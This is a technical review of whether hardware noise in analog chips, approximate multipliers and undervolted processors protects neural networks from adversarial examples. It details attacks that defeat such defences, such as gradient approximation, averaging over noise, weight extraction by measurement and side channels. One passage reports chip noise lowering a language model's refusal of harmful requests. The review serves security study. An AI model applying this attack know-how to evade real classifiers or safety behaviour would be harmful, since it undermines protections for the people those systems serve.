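Lv and colleagues also found that device variation made the network less robust to ordinary PGD, the opposite of the Yale result. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.68% on a graphics processor to 30.90% on the simulated RRAM, while clean accuracy rose from 85.11% to 91.13%. Retraining the network to tolerate faults seems to have partly undone its adversarial training, so the variation itself may not be the cause. However, *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (2024) reports that such retraining improved robustness when cells were stuck at one value, even if the designers knew little about the faults in advance.

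VADER depends on measuring the chip, which is realistic if the attacker has it. *Fault-Aware Adversary Attack Analyses and Enhancement for RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Accelerator* notes that standard memory tests locate faulty cells and that the chip's own read function reveals the variation in the others. An attacker could also heat the chip to create more faults. *Laser Fault Injection in Memristor-Based Accelerators for AI/ML and Neuromorphic Computing* (Rahman and Burleson, 2025) reports circuit simulations in which shining a laser on the cells made it possible to infer stored weights with up to 99.7% accuracy.

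Lv and colleagues suggest including the chip's measured variation in adversarial training and report that this resists VADER. The defender then also benefits from knowing the faults, and the protection comes from training rather than from keeping the faults secret.

Device variation is no more reliable for protecting privacy. In *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*, Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct typical training inputs from networks on simulated RRAM, using EOT to average over the device noise. Noise in the weights made the reconstructions worse, but shifts in the neurons' firing thresholds made them up to 51.8% more similar to the originals.

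## IBM's phase-change memory chip

The Purdue and Yale studies only simulated their crossbars. In a February 2025 *Nature Communications* paper, Lammie and colleagues at IBM's laboratory near Zurich reported the first such test on a physical analog chip. The chip was harder to fool than digital versions of the same network, even when the attacker could run trial inputs on it. But when they studied the chip's noise sources separately, fixed errors protected the network just as well as changing ones, so the protection probably doesn't come from unpredictability.

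### How the chip stores a weight

IBM's HERMES Project Chip has 64 cores. Each contains a crossbar of 256 × 256 cells, so the chip can hold 4,194,304 weights. The cells use phase-change memory (PCM), which contains a material that conducts well when its atoms form a crystal and badly when they are disordered. Short electrical pulses set the conductance by changing how much of the material is crystalline.

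Programming noise is the error that remains after the chip has written a weight. The chip sends a pulse, reads the cell back, corrects it, and repeats until the conductance is close to the target. If it aims for 50 microsiemens and stops at 51.2, every later multiplication uses roughly 51.2 until the cell is rewritten. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas et al., 2025) reports that programming noise is the main kind of noise on this chip. The errors are larger in cells with high conductance, but smaller relative to the values stored there.

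Read noise might then make the cell at 51.2 act like 51.0 in one run and 51.5 in the next. Amplifiers and other circuits at the edge of the crossbar add output noise, which also changes with every run. The conductances drift downwards over hours and days as well.

### Training the network for the noise

Engineers usually prepare a network for such a chip with hardware-aware training. During training, software adds random errors to the weights each time the network processes an input, then uses the resulting mistakes to update the clean weights. The network gradually settles on weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. For each group of weights $w$ that feeds one output, Büchel and colleagues use

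$$w^{\text{noisy}} = w + \gamma\,\max(|w|)\,\tau, \qquad \tau \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

where γ sets the strength of the noise and τ is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. If the largest weight in the group is 0.5 and γ is 0.02, each weight receives an error with a standard deviation of 0.01. They also clip the largest weights after every update, because one very large weight forces the others into the low-conductance range, where errors do the most harm. For language models, clipping helped more than the noise did.

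Rasch, Mackin and colleagues developed the approach with a realistic crossbar model and tested it on several types of network in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (2023). Lammie and colleagues later applied it to a small image classifier, using weight noise with a standard deviation of 0.08.

The retrained network was also harder to attack when run in ordinary software with no noise. That part of the robustness comes from the training and doesn't require an analog chip. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* found a similar benefit and speculates that the noise acts as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. But its evidence is limited because it tested a network with 32 hidden neurons against an attack that takes a single gradient step.

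### Five versions of one network

The main experiment compared five versions of a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. The table gives the accuracy without an attack for these five and for two larger networks that Lammie and colleagues tested only in simulation.

| Version | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Larger image network, iNaturalist | RoBERTa, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, in software | 88.42% | 60.09% | 86.20% |
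| Retrained with noise, in software | 87.80% | 59.31% | 85.72% |
| Retrained, digital hardware with 4-bit weights | 86.56% | 58.27% | 82.69% |
| Retrained, simulated analog chip | 84.85% | 57.66% | 81.96% |
| Retrained, physical analog chip | 84.31% | – | – |

The physical chip is 4.11 points less accurate than the original network. Retraining accounts for 0.62 points of this and the hardware for the remaining 3.49.

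Lammie and colleagues used PGD, Square Attack and OnePixel. OnePixel changes one or a few pixels, using the network's scores to search for the most damaging change. For every attack, they increased the number of iterations and the size of the allowed change together, stopping before a person would have given the picture a different label. They measured success only on pictures the network had classified correctly before the attack.

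Under all three attacks, the original network was the easiest to fool, followed by the retrained network in software, the digital hardware and finally the physical chip. This is the reverse of the order of accuracy in the table.

The paper shows the chip's success rates only as curves. For ordinary software, the supplement gives rates of 85.34% for a two-step PGD attack and 64.81% for a three-pixel OnePixel attack. Neither source gives the chip's robust accuracy at a standard budget such as 8/255, so it can't be compared directly with the published figures for adversarially trained networks.

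Measuring attack success only on correctly classified pictures also favours the chip a little. As in Gao and colleagues' example, noise can improve this score without raising the total number of correct answers under attack. In the supplement's figures, a software network with 88.39% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 85.34% gets 13.0% of all pictures right under attack. The chip would get more right if the attack's success rate against it were below 84.6%, so the distortion is less than a percentage point. But for a weak attack with a 10% success rate against the software network, the rate against the chip would have to be below 5.6% for the chip to give more correct answers. The curves therefore exaggerate the chip's advantage mainly for weak attacks.

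A more serious problem is that the physical chip was tested differently from the other versions. The attacker made and tried adversarial examples on the same version in every other case, but attacked the physical chip with examples made on the simulated one. This was a transfer attack, although between two very similar versions. The simulated chip gave similar results when attacked directly, which suggests that differences between simulation and hardware explain little of the robustness.

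Lammie and colleagues chose Square Attack and OnePixel partly because these attacks use no gradients, so gradient masking can't affect them. But noise can still mislead such attacks, as Random Logit Scaling did. It can also make Square Attack's adversarial examples fail, because they tend to succeed only narrowly. They left all other attack settings at the software library's defaults, which weren't chosen with a noisy chip in mind.

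### Fixed noise protects as well as fresh noise

To find out where the robustness came from, Lammie and colleagues went back to the simulated chip and switched on one source of noise at a time. The noise was either in the weights or at the crossbar's outputs, and it was either fixed or redrawn during operation. They scaled each source so that it lowered accuracy by the same five points, then ran the PGD attack.

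Output noise protected the network better than weight noise. Lammie and colleagues suggest this is because the effect of weight noise depends on the input. If every input to a crossbar doubles, the errors from weight noise double along with the correct result. Output noise stays the same size, so it does the most damage to weak signals. When they mixed the two kinds of noise and kept the loss of accuracy the same, attacks succeeded more often as the share of weight noise grew.

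Whether the noise changed or stayed fixed made no difference to the attack's success. This fits poorly with the usual explanation, which Lammie and colleagues also give in their introduction, that an attacker struggles because the chip never behaves the same way twice. A network with fixed errors in its weights is deterministic. Lucas and colleagues found much the same in software, where two of their three random defences were about as robust with a fixed seed.

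The actual source of the protection depends on whether the simulated chip had the same fixed errors during the attack and the evaluation. If it did, the attacker had the exact network, with nothing hidden or unpredictable about it, and the robustness must come from how the errors change the network's answers or from a poor attack. If the simulation instead drew new errors for the evaluation, the attacker prepared examples on one chip and was scored on another. Fixed and changing noise were then equally unknown to the attacker and would naturally protect equally well. In that case, an attacker could measure the fixed noise and remove its protection.

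The Methods section doesn't establish which explanation is right. It describes a simulation that drew the fixed noise once and redrew the changing noise for every batch of pictures. The attack handled one picture at a time, so the changing noise was probably different by the time of the evaluation. Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times, but they don't say whether the repetitions kept the fixed noise that the attacker had faced. Attacking one fixed-noise network using its own weights, and then using weights from another draw of the noise, would distinguish between the two explanations.

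Attacks succeeded less often as Lammie and colleagues increased the weight noise, but accuracy also fell, with the loss growing from one point to 20. Noise that lowered accuracy by one or 2.5 points gave much less protection than the real chip has. At those levels its standard deviation was about 0.08, the same as in training if both figures use the same scale. That would fit Gao and colleagues' finding that noise stops protecting a network once training has made the network insensitive to it. In a simulation of drift over a week, accuracy likewise fell, from 87.06% to 80.87%, while robustness tended to rise.

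### Attacking through the chip itself

Lammie and colleagues then gave the attacker full access to the physical chip. The intended weights are of limited use for computing gradients, because programming noise has changed them. The attacker therefore estimates the weights that the chip really uses:

$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{G} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \lVert G x_b - \tilde{y}_b \rVert_2$$

Here $x_b$ is a test input to one crossbar, $\tilde{y}_b$ is the noisy output that the attacker measures, and $\hat{G}$ is the matrix that best reproduces all $B$ outputs. (This formula adds up the lengths of the errors. Squaring them first gives ordinary least squares, and the two answers should be close.) The PGD attack goes as follows:

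1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and fit $\hat{G}$ to the outputs.
2. Run the current altered picture through the chip, and record the input to every layer and the final scores.
3. Build a copy of the network in software from the fitted weights and the recorded values.
4. Compute the gradient through the copy. Where the chip rounds a value and leaves no slope, use a straight-through gradient, which treats the output as if it were equal to the input.
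5. Change the picture along the gradient and return to step 2.

This is BPDA with a measured copy of the hardware. OnePixel needs only the scores, so it skips the fitting.

The fit should be accurate. Each output of a full crossbar depends on 256 weights, so 2,000 measurements provide almost eight for every unknown. If each output has a random error of standard deviation σ and the inputs have standard deviation $s$, the usual formula for least squares puts the error in each fitted weight at about

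$$\frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{2000-256}} \approx \frac{\sigma}{42\,s}$$

which is 42 times smaller than the error from testing that cell once with an input of size $s$. The attacker therefore learns the programming noise well, unless the weights drift much during the measurements.

Examples made on the physical chip fooled it more often than those made on the simulated one, so knowing the device helped the attacker. Even so, the examples made on the physical chip succeeded less often than attacks on the digital hardware. The analog chip kept more of its advantage than Purdue's simulated crossbars had, although the attack was slow and Lammie and colleagues could try it on only 1,000 pictures.

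The paper doesn't describe any averaging over repeated runs. The attacker measured the fixed part of the noise but apparently took each gradient from a single run, with its read and output noise. Gao and colleagues showed that taking many small steps can average out noise much as repeated runs would, but an attack with few steps gets little of this benefit. The reported robustness is therefore an upper bound, and repeated runs could lower it.

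The noise study makes this gap more important, because output noise protected best and, on a real chip, changes with every run. In the supplement, output noise that changes with every run lowers accuracy by five points at a standard deviation of 0.41 and by one point at 0.285. An attacker who feeds each crossbar the same inputs twice and averages the results reduces the standard deviation from 0.41 to 0.29. Two runs per layer might therefore be enough to give gradients about as clean as those from a chip that loses only one point. The final picture would still have to fool the noisy chip, so we can't tell from this how many attacks would succeed.

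A faster attack would compute the pictures in software. The fitted weights give the attacker an ordinary software network, on which they could run thousands of PGD steps, averaging over simulated output noise, before sending only the finished pictures to the chip. This would avoid the slow hardware and most of the drift.

### How hard the measurements are

Lammie and colleagues reply that few attackers could do any of this. Measuring a crossbar takes detailed knowledge of the hardware, the necessary signals may be inaccessible, and a realistic simulation takes a long time to build. They add that examples made for one chip are specific to it, so they would be of little use against many chips at once.

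Their main experiment weakens the last point. It used adversarial examples made with a simulation of the chip type, without measurements of the particular device under attack. These fooled the physical chip about as often as the simulated one. Measuring the device raised the success rate, but an attacker who wants to fool many chips can accept the lower rate.

The researchers recorded the signals inside the chip with IBM's software. They suggest that an outsider could instead probe the voltages or use a side channel, meaning a physical trace of the computation such as its power consumption. Sapui (2026) studies such attacks on several kinds of hardware in *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators*, a doctoral dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and concludes that robustness to noise does not provide resilience to targeted physical attacks.

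Sapui simulated crossbars for analog in-memory computing with two other memory types, resistive and magnetic, and recovered fixed weights through correlation and profiling attacks. In a typical correlation attack, the attacker guesses a weight, predicts how the chip's power consumption would vary with the input if the guess were right, and keeps the guess that best matches the measurements. In a profiling attack, the attacker first learns what the power traces look like for known values. Random telegraph noise, in which a cell's conductance jumps between levels, and differences between devices both left patterns in the traces that depended on the stored data. Lammie and colleagues count telegraph noise among the things that make the chip hard to attack, so it may help some attackers and hinder others.

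These simulations suggest that an attacker may not need a direct connection to every crossbar, though they don't cover phase-change memory. Rahman and Burleson (2025), in *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, also treat the extraction of stored weights from compromised hardware as a threat designers must counter, mainly because the weights are valuable property.

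An attacker with physical access can also disturb the computation instead of changing the input. Hyperdimensional computing represents data as very long vectors and tolerates many random errors. But in Sapui's experiments on reprogrammable digital chips, carefully timed voltage faults still caused misclassifications that the attacker had chosen.

### Larger networks and language models

Lammie and colleagues repeated the main comparison in simulation for two networks too large for the chip. One sorts photographs from the iNaturalist collection into 10,000 species of plants and animals. The simulated analog version was again the hardest to fool under all three attacks.

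The other is RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters. It reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack uses gradients to search for a distribution of altered texts that mislead the model, with a penalty for changing the meaning. The simulated analog chip was more robust than the software and digital versions over a range of settings, but 4.24 points less accurate than the original.

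Some of the altered texts are barely English. A question about visiting historic sights and museums became "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional„ movie?", so the original label may no longer apply. The success rates therefore mix real mistakes with answers to broken questions, which makes the text result harder to interpret than the image results.

In a later study, Büchel and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the attack paper, simulated the chip's programming noise in Phi-3-mini, a language model with about four billion parameters, and measured how often it refused harmful requests. Without retraining, the noise reduced refusals from 82.0% to 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.7 points over ten draws of the noise, so two chips programmed with the same model could refuse at noticeably different rates. Refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 18.4% to 11.4%. After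 hardware-aware training, the noise reduced refusals of harmful requests only from 81.5% to 80.7%.

A smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, refused slightly more harmful requests with noise than without, so the noise has no consistent effect on safety. The requests were ordinary harmful prompts, not optimised to exploit the chip. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also measured tolerance of noise rather than resistance to an attacker. It argues that models which write one word at a time are especially vulnerable to noise, because each error becomes part of the context for the next word, and that models which repeatedly revise a whole passage cope better.

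### What happens as the chips improve

Lammie and colleagues expect the robustness to shrink as devices and error-correction methods improve. Progress since then supports this expectation. In *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues (2026) review several ways to reduce errors, including splitting each weight across several cells and using a digital processor to refine an analog result.

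Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, get similar benefits without changing the hardware or retraining the network. They subtract the average input, which a digital circuit can account for exactly, and spread large values evenly over the crossbar with a rotation that they later undo. On simulated resistive memory, this raised an image classifier's accuracy from 37.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.5% in software. They ran no attacks, but if the protection depends on how much the noise lowers accuracy, as the noise study suggests, a chip that loses 1.6 points should have less protection than one that loses four.

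Lammie and colleagues propose that designers keep some noise, or add it deliberately, and place it at the outputs where it protects best. Unlike the chip's inherent noise, added noise is justified only if its protection outweighs the accuracy it takes away. A digital chip could add the same noise with a random number generator, so the defence would no longer depend on analog hardware. Attackers could then test it with the averaging methods that defeated earlier random defences in software.

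## Arithmetic errors: approximate multipliers and lowered voltage

Digital circuits make arithmetic errors too, either because engineers have simplified them to save energy or because their supply voltage is too low. A simplified multiplier returns the same wrong product every time it receives the same two numbers. Low voltage causes faults that differ between chips and can change from run to run. Researchers have proposed both as defences, but mostly tested them against attackers who didn't reproduce the errors. A 2026 experiment avoids this problem by using the faults only during training.

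### A multiplier that only copies bits

In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) replaced the exact multipliers in two image classifiers with simpler, inexact ones. A computer stores a fractional number in a form like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. An error in the exponent could change a result enormously, so they kept the exponent calculation exact and simplified only the multiplication of mantissas, which uses 81% of a multiplier's power.

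The circuit works like long multiplication on paper. It multiplies each bit of one number by each bit of the other, then adds up these partial products with a grid of small circuits called full adders. A full adder takes two bits, A and B, and a carry from its neighbour, and returns a sum bit and a new carry. The simplified version returns B as the sum and A as the carry:

| A | B | Carry in | Exact sum | Exact carry | Simplified sum | Simplified carry | Error in value |
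|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Let C be the incoming carry. An outgoing carry counts as 2, so the exact adder returns A + B + C and the simplified one returns 2A + B, an error of A − C. Four simplified adders in a row, with the carry passing from right to left, would return 3 for 6 + 3 and 19 for 9 + 3.

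The rule is also easy to copy. A simplified adder only passes on two of its inputs, so every output bit of the grid is a copy of a single partial product. Anyone who knows the wiring can reproduce the 48-bit product of two 24-bit mantissas with at most 48 AND operations.

The products are wrong by 33% on average, but the classifiers lose little accuracy. LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, went from 97.93% accuracy to 97.67%, and AlexNet, a larger one tested on CIFAR-10, from 81% to 80%. Neither needed retraining, and the multiplier used about half the energy. The accuracy loss may be small partly because the errors are mostly in the same direction. In 96% of random trials, the simplified product was larger in absolute value than the exact one, and the error tended to grow with the numbers being multiplied.

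Guesmi and colleagues think that this also explains the robustness. The errors amplify a filter's response where the picture matches it well, so the network becomes more confident. With the simplified multiplier, the probabilities of the top two classes differed by more than 0.8 for 74.5% of digits, compared with fewer than 20% before. But confidence is weak evidence of robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten would also make it more confident without changing any of its answers.

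### Attacks that didn't use the multiplier

In the transfer test, the attacker knew the network's weights but assumed exact arithmetic. In the query test, the attacker trained a substitute on labels from the simplified LeNet-5 and attacked the substitute. Every attack had a 100% success rate against the exact networks. The table gives the success rates against the simplified ones.

| Attack | LeNet-5, transfer | AlexNet, transfer | LeNet-5, substitute |
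|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 12% | 38% | 22% |
| PGD | 28% | 31% | 0% |
| JSMA (changes few pixels) | 9% | 32% | 13% |
| Carlini–Wagner (smallest change) | 1% | 17% | 0% |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| Local search (uses scores) | 18% | 36% | 26% |
| Boundary attack (uses labels) | 17% | 37% | 27% |
| HopSkipJump (uses labels) | 2% | 12% | 0% |

Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump have the lowest rates in both transfer columns. Both look for the smallest change that fools the network, so their examples barely fool it and almost any disturbance can undo them, as happened on the simulated crossbars. Local search, the boundary attack and HopSkipJump do not need the network's weights and could have queried the simplified network directly, but in these tests they ran on the exact network or on the substitute.

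Oddly, PGD succeeded on 28% of digits when the attacker assumed exact arithmetic, but on none when the attacker built a substitute from the simplified network's answers. The substitute was probably a poor one. Guesmi and colleagues don't state a perturbation budget for any of these tests, so the success rates are hard to compare with those for other defences.

### The white-box tests

The white-box attacker had the simplified multiplier as well as the weights. Emulating the multiplier in software took five to six days per adversarial example, so Guesmi and colleagues tried only Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool on a limited number of digits. Both attacks still succeeded but required larger changes to the pictures. The Euclidean distance between the original and the altered picture rose by an average of 1.23 with Carlini–Wagner and 5.12 with DeepFool.

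Both attacks look for the nearest picture that the network gets wrong, so the large gap between 1.23 and 5.12 suggests that DeepFool searched badly on the simplified network. The smaller figure is the better estimate of the added protection, and a stronger attack could reduce it further.

In *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), the same group built a faster version for 16-bit numbers and could finally run PGD with 40 steps. At a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the simplified LeNet-5 kept 80% accuracy under the one-step FGSM attack and 85% under PGD. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.06, accuracy was 80% under FGSM and 90% under PGD.

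The LeNet-5 result can't be real robustness. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square by setting each pixel to 0.5. The network has to give these identical squares the same label, so it will be right about a tenth of the time. An accuracy of 85% means that PGD missed even these simple adversarial examples. PGD also reduced accuracy less than its one-step version did on both datasets, which is another warning sign of gradient masking.

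Guesmi and colleagues found the cause themselves when they plotted the gradients. Many entries were almost zero, and stacking several simplified layers made the gradient vanish. They present this as part of how the defence works, since an attacker with no gradient can't take a step. But this is gradient masking, and attackers already had ways around it.

### An error that anyone can copy

The 2020 paper described the errors as difficult to predict or model. It claimed an advantage over networks with rounded weights, which are deterministic, so attackers can reverse-engineer them. In 2022 the group repeated that claim but conceded that the noise "is not time-variant for the same input". They now expected adaptive attacks to be possible, using a surrogate function in place of the missing gradient, but did not try one. They suggested adding errors that change over time.

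The obvious attack to try is BPDA, in the form the Purdue group used on simulated crossbars. The attacker would run each picture through a copy of the simplified network and compute the gradient as if the multiplications had been exact. Averaging isn't necessary, because the network gives the same output every time. The copy should also run fast enough. A mantissa in the 16-bit format has only seven stored bits, so a table of 128 × 128 = 16,384 products would describe the multiplier completely. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) used such tables for 8-bit multipliers, and one evaluation of ResNet-50, a much larger network, took 88 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor.

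Samavatian, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), an outside group, make the same criticism in *DNNShield*. The errors depend only on the input, so an attacker could reproduce them and get around the defence. The group also found an attack that doesn't require reproducing the errors. They made adversarial examples on the exact versions of two large ImageNet classifiers, continuing until the exact network was very confident in the wrong answer. They then used these examples to attack the same classifiers running with approximate 8-bit multipliers from a public library instead of the original design.

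The approximate networks corrected many of the mild examples but fewer than 20% of the most confident ones. Treating disagreement between the exact and approximate networks as an alarm worked better at first. For one multiplier and the VGG-16 network, the alarm caught 68% of mild Carlini–Wagner examples but only 7% of strong ones. On ResNet-50 it caught 11% of the mild examples and none of the strong ones. The strong examples were further from the original picture, about four times as far for VGG-16, so part of the attack's success comes from the larger perturbation. Even so, an attacker who knows nothing about the multiplier can beat the defence by pushing the picture well past the decision boundary.

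### Does every approximate multiplier help?

If inexact arithmetic in general protected networks, any approximate multiplier would provide the defence. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this with ten attacks on several approximate designs, using handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. In the worst case, the same attack lowered accuracy by 0.06% in the exact network and 53% in an approximate one. They conclude that approximation is not a universal defence.

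Askarizadeh and colleagues also got mixed results when they tested six multiplier settings against FGSM, PGD and a similar attack to PGD. Some settings raised robust accuracy by 10 to 12 points, and others lowered it by as much as 30. The largest loss came from a multiplier that keeps only three of the eight bits, which had already reduced ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 93.54% to 86.16%.

The gains may be partly luck. For LeNet-5, all the reported changes are multiples of 1.5625%, or one picture in 64, so the test set probably had only 64 pictures. The best improvement for that network is one picture. If the other test sets were about as small, the largest gain among many comparisons could easily reach 10 points by chance.

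### Random errors that grow with confidence

Samavatian and colleagues propose replacing fixed errors with random ones. Their system, DNNShield, runs each picture through the exact network, then again with some of the smaller weights randomly removed. It removes more weights when the first run gives a higher confidence score. If the two sets of probabilities differ too much, DNNShield treats the picture as adversarial, and if the difference is borderline, it runs the network again with new random choices. It caught 86% of adversarial examples on VGG-16 and 88% on ResNet-50, and wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary pictures.

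The tests also included attackers who knew the design. One attack searched for a picture that the network would misclassify with output probabilities matching those of an ordinary picture from the target class. At moderate settings, the defence caught 84% to 100% of these pictures. At the most aggressive setting, it caught only 39% on ResNet-50, but the distortion was plainly visible and the attack fooled the undefended network only 31% of the time.

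This attack optimises the wrong quantity. DNNShield measures how much the probabilities change when weights are removed, and a picture can match an ordinary one in the exact network even though removing weights changes its probabilities by a very different amount. A more direct attack would draw several random sets of weights to remove at each step and minimise the average change. Samavatian and colleagues tried EOT with the defence's own variable noise and report that it "could not converge", but they don't give the number of draws. An attack that fails to converge may only need more draws or smaller steps, as with the random defences in software.

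### How low voltage causes faults

A processor works in steps set by a clock. In each step, signals pass through a chain of logic gates, and the circuit stores whatever value has arrived when the next tick comes. The time a gate needs to switch is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{V}{(V - V_{th})^{\alpha}}$$

where $V$ is the supply voltage, $V_{th}$ is the threshold at which a transistor switches on, and α is a constant between 1 and 2. As $V$ approaches the threshold, the gates slow down.

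Suppose the threshold is 0.35 volts and α is 1.3. Lowering the supply from 1.031 to 0.806 volts makes every gate about 32% slower. A chain of gates that used 70% of the clock step now uses 92% and still finishes in time, but one that used 80% now needs 105%. The circuit then stores that chain's value before it is ready, which engineers call a timing fault, and some of the bits may be wrong.

Faults become far more frequent when the voltage drops by a few more millivolts. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, lowered the voltage of an Intel processor and counted multiplications until one went wrong. They saw one fault in a billion multiplications at 107 millivolts below normal, and one in 100,000 at 115 millivolts below. Lowering the voltage too far crashed the whole system.

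These faults are harder to classify as fixed or fresh noise. Manufacturing differences determine which chains are slowest, so the weak spots vary between chips but stay in the same place on each one. Whether a weak chain fails at a given moment depends on the numbers passing through it, the values left from the previous step and the temperature. Islam and colleagues describe the result as random, but an attacker who repeats the same sequence of inputs repeats the first two conditions. Of the factors they list, only temperature can then vary. They accept that on one chip, at a given voltage and temperature, the faults should be systematic.

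### A defence that differs from chip to chip

*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) bases its defence on the faults that repeat. The manufacturer finds the voltage at which a device starts to make mistakes. The device then retrains its network briefly at that voltage, on less than 0.6% of the original training data, so that the network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly despite the faults. In use, the device classifies each picture once at normal voltage and once at low voltage, and rejects the picture if the answers differ.

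This detection method caught 90% of adversarial examples on average for VGG-16 and 77% for a CIFAR-10 network. Higher fault rates caught more adversarial examples but let fewer ordinary pictures pass. On VGG-16, raising the rate from 0.02% to 2% increased detection from 81% to 97%, while the share of ordinary pictures that passed fell to 80%. Detection uses about 70% more energy because it needs a second run. The low-voltage run alone uses about 30% less energy, but it correctly labels only 50% to 55% of adversarial examples.

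Majumdar and colleagues argue that informed attackers will fail because each device has its own faults. They tested two such attackers, both using the Carlini–Wagner attack. One had no device and added random errors to the network while making the examples. The other had a device with the same defence but different faults. The table gives the share of examples that got past the victim's device:

| Fault rate | Attacker adds random errors | Attacker uses another device |
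|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.4% | 10% | 12% |
| 0.8% | 4% | 5% |
| 1% | 1% | 2% |
| 2% | 0% | 0% |

Neither attacker had the victim's own device. This case matters because the defence is meant for phones and cars, whose owners can run as many trial inputs as they like. The researchers stress that the faults recur in the same places, so an owner could measure them or run a hardware-in-the-loop attack. In the earlier test on analog chips with different converter errors, examples easily fooled the chip they were made on.

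The test also left out the strongest examples. *DNNShield*, which the same four researchers later co-wrote, shows that very confident examples defeat errors of a fixed size. One attack appears in both papers with the same average distortion, 3.56, and *DNNShield* lists that version as the mild one. Nobody seems to have run the strong version against undervolting.

### A malware detector with changing faults

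Islam and colleagues applied low voltage to a different kind of classifier, a hardware malware detector. It monitors which types of instruction a program executes and uses a small neural network to classify the program as malicious or harmless. Attackers can fool it by inserting instructions that have no effect, such as adding zero to a number. Without the defence, inserting one such instruction in each block of code lowered the detection rate from about 92% to 24%.

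The attackers trained a copy of the detector without its weights, by submitting programs and recording the verdicts. The copy agreed with the original 99.1% of the time. When one operation in ten was faulty, agreement fell to 75.5%, or to 86.0% if the attackers had the detector's own training data. The faults lowered the detector's accuracy by about two percentage points.

These are black-box tests, in which the attacker never sees the network or its faults. An attacker adapting to changing verdicts could submit each program several times and keep the most common verdict, a version of the averaging attack that needs only labels. A detector that is harder to copy isn't necessarily harder to evade. Islam and colleagues report that disguised malware got through more often as the fault rate rose, which they attribute to the loss of accuracy.

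Repeated checks favour the defender in malware detection. If an image classifier's answers vary, an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. By contrast, a malware detector keeps checking a program while it runs, so the program has to pass every check, and fresh noise each time gives the defender another chance to catch it.

The defence itself needs protection, because software that can lower the voltage can also return it to normal. Islam and colleagues suggest checking the voltage during each detection and giving the detector exclusive control over its own voltage supply.

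### Lowering the voltage only during training

In *Faults That Fortify*, Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026) use the faults to train a network rather than to disguise one. They lowered the voltage of an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics processor, from 1.031 to 0.806 volts throughout training, without changing its clock speed. After training, the network ran at normal voltage. They trained three small networks this way on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and compared each with an identical network trained at normal voltage from the same starting weights.

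In every comparison, the network trained at low voltage was more accurate under PGD with 100 steps, and the gap widened as the budget grew. The reported power saving is 38.8% for two of the networks and 33.9% for the third, which needed 0.837 volts to remain stable. Dynamic power is proportional to the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage from 1.031 to 0.806 volts would cut it by 38.9%. This close match suggests that the researchers may have calculated the saving, and they don't describe a measurement. A real chip also loses some power to leakage, which falls more slowly as the voltage drops.

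An attacker can know everything about the network, including the weights and the exact arithmetic. The network contains no secret and no randomness, so ordinary PGD has correct gradients and the objections to the other defences in this section don't apply. Omidi and colleagues claim that the errors lead training to a better network, much as deliberate noise in the weights did for IBM's analog chip. They suggest that the errors favour solutions whose answers change less under small disturbances.

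The evidence for this is still limited. PGD was the only attack tested, and it can stall even on exact arithmetic if a network is so confident that its loss is nearly flat. The stronger AutoAttack would be a better check. All the networks were small, and the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of them. Omidi and colleagues think that its many layers absorb small errors before they reach the output. If so, the method may help larger networks less.

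Chance is another possible explanation. Tiny rounding differences can make two training runs produce quite different networks, even from the same starting weights, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. If voltage had no effect, all six comparisons (three networks with two kinds of training) would favour low voltage about once in 64 attempts. Repeating the runs with several seeds would settle this. Adding errors of the same size in software at normal voltage would show whether low voltage has any benefit besides saving energy.

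### Faults too small to defend anything

Before training a network, Omidi and colleagues ran a billion multiplications at the lowest stable voltage and checked every bit of the results. Nearly all the flipped bits were in the mantissa, where a flip usually changes a number only slightly. A trained network was almost exactly as accurate at this voltage as at the normal one.

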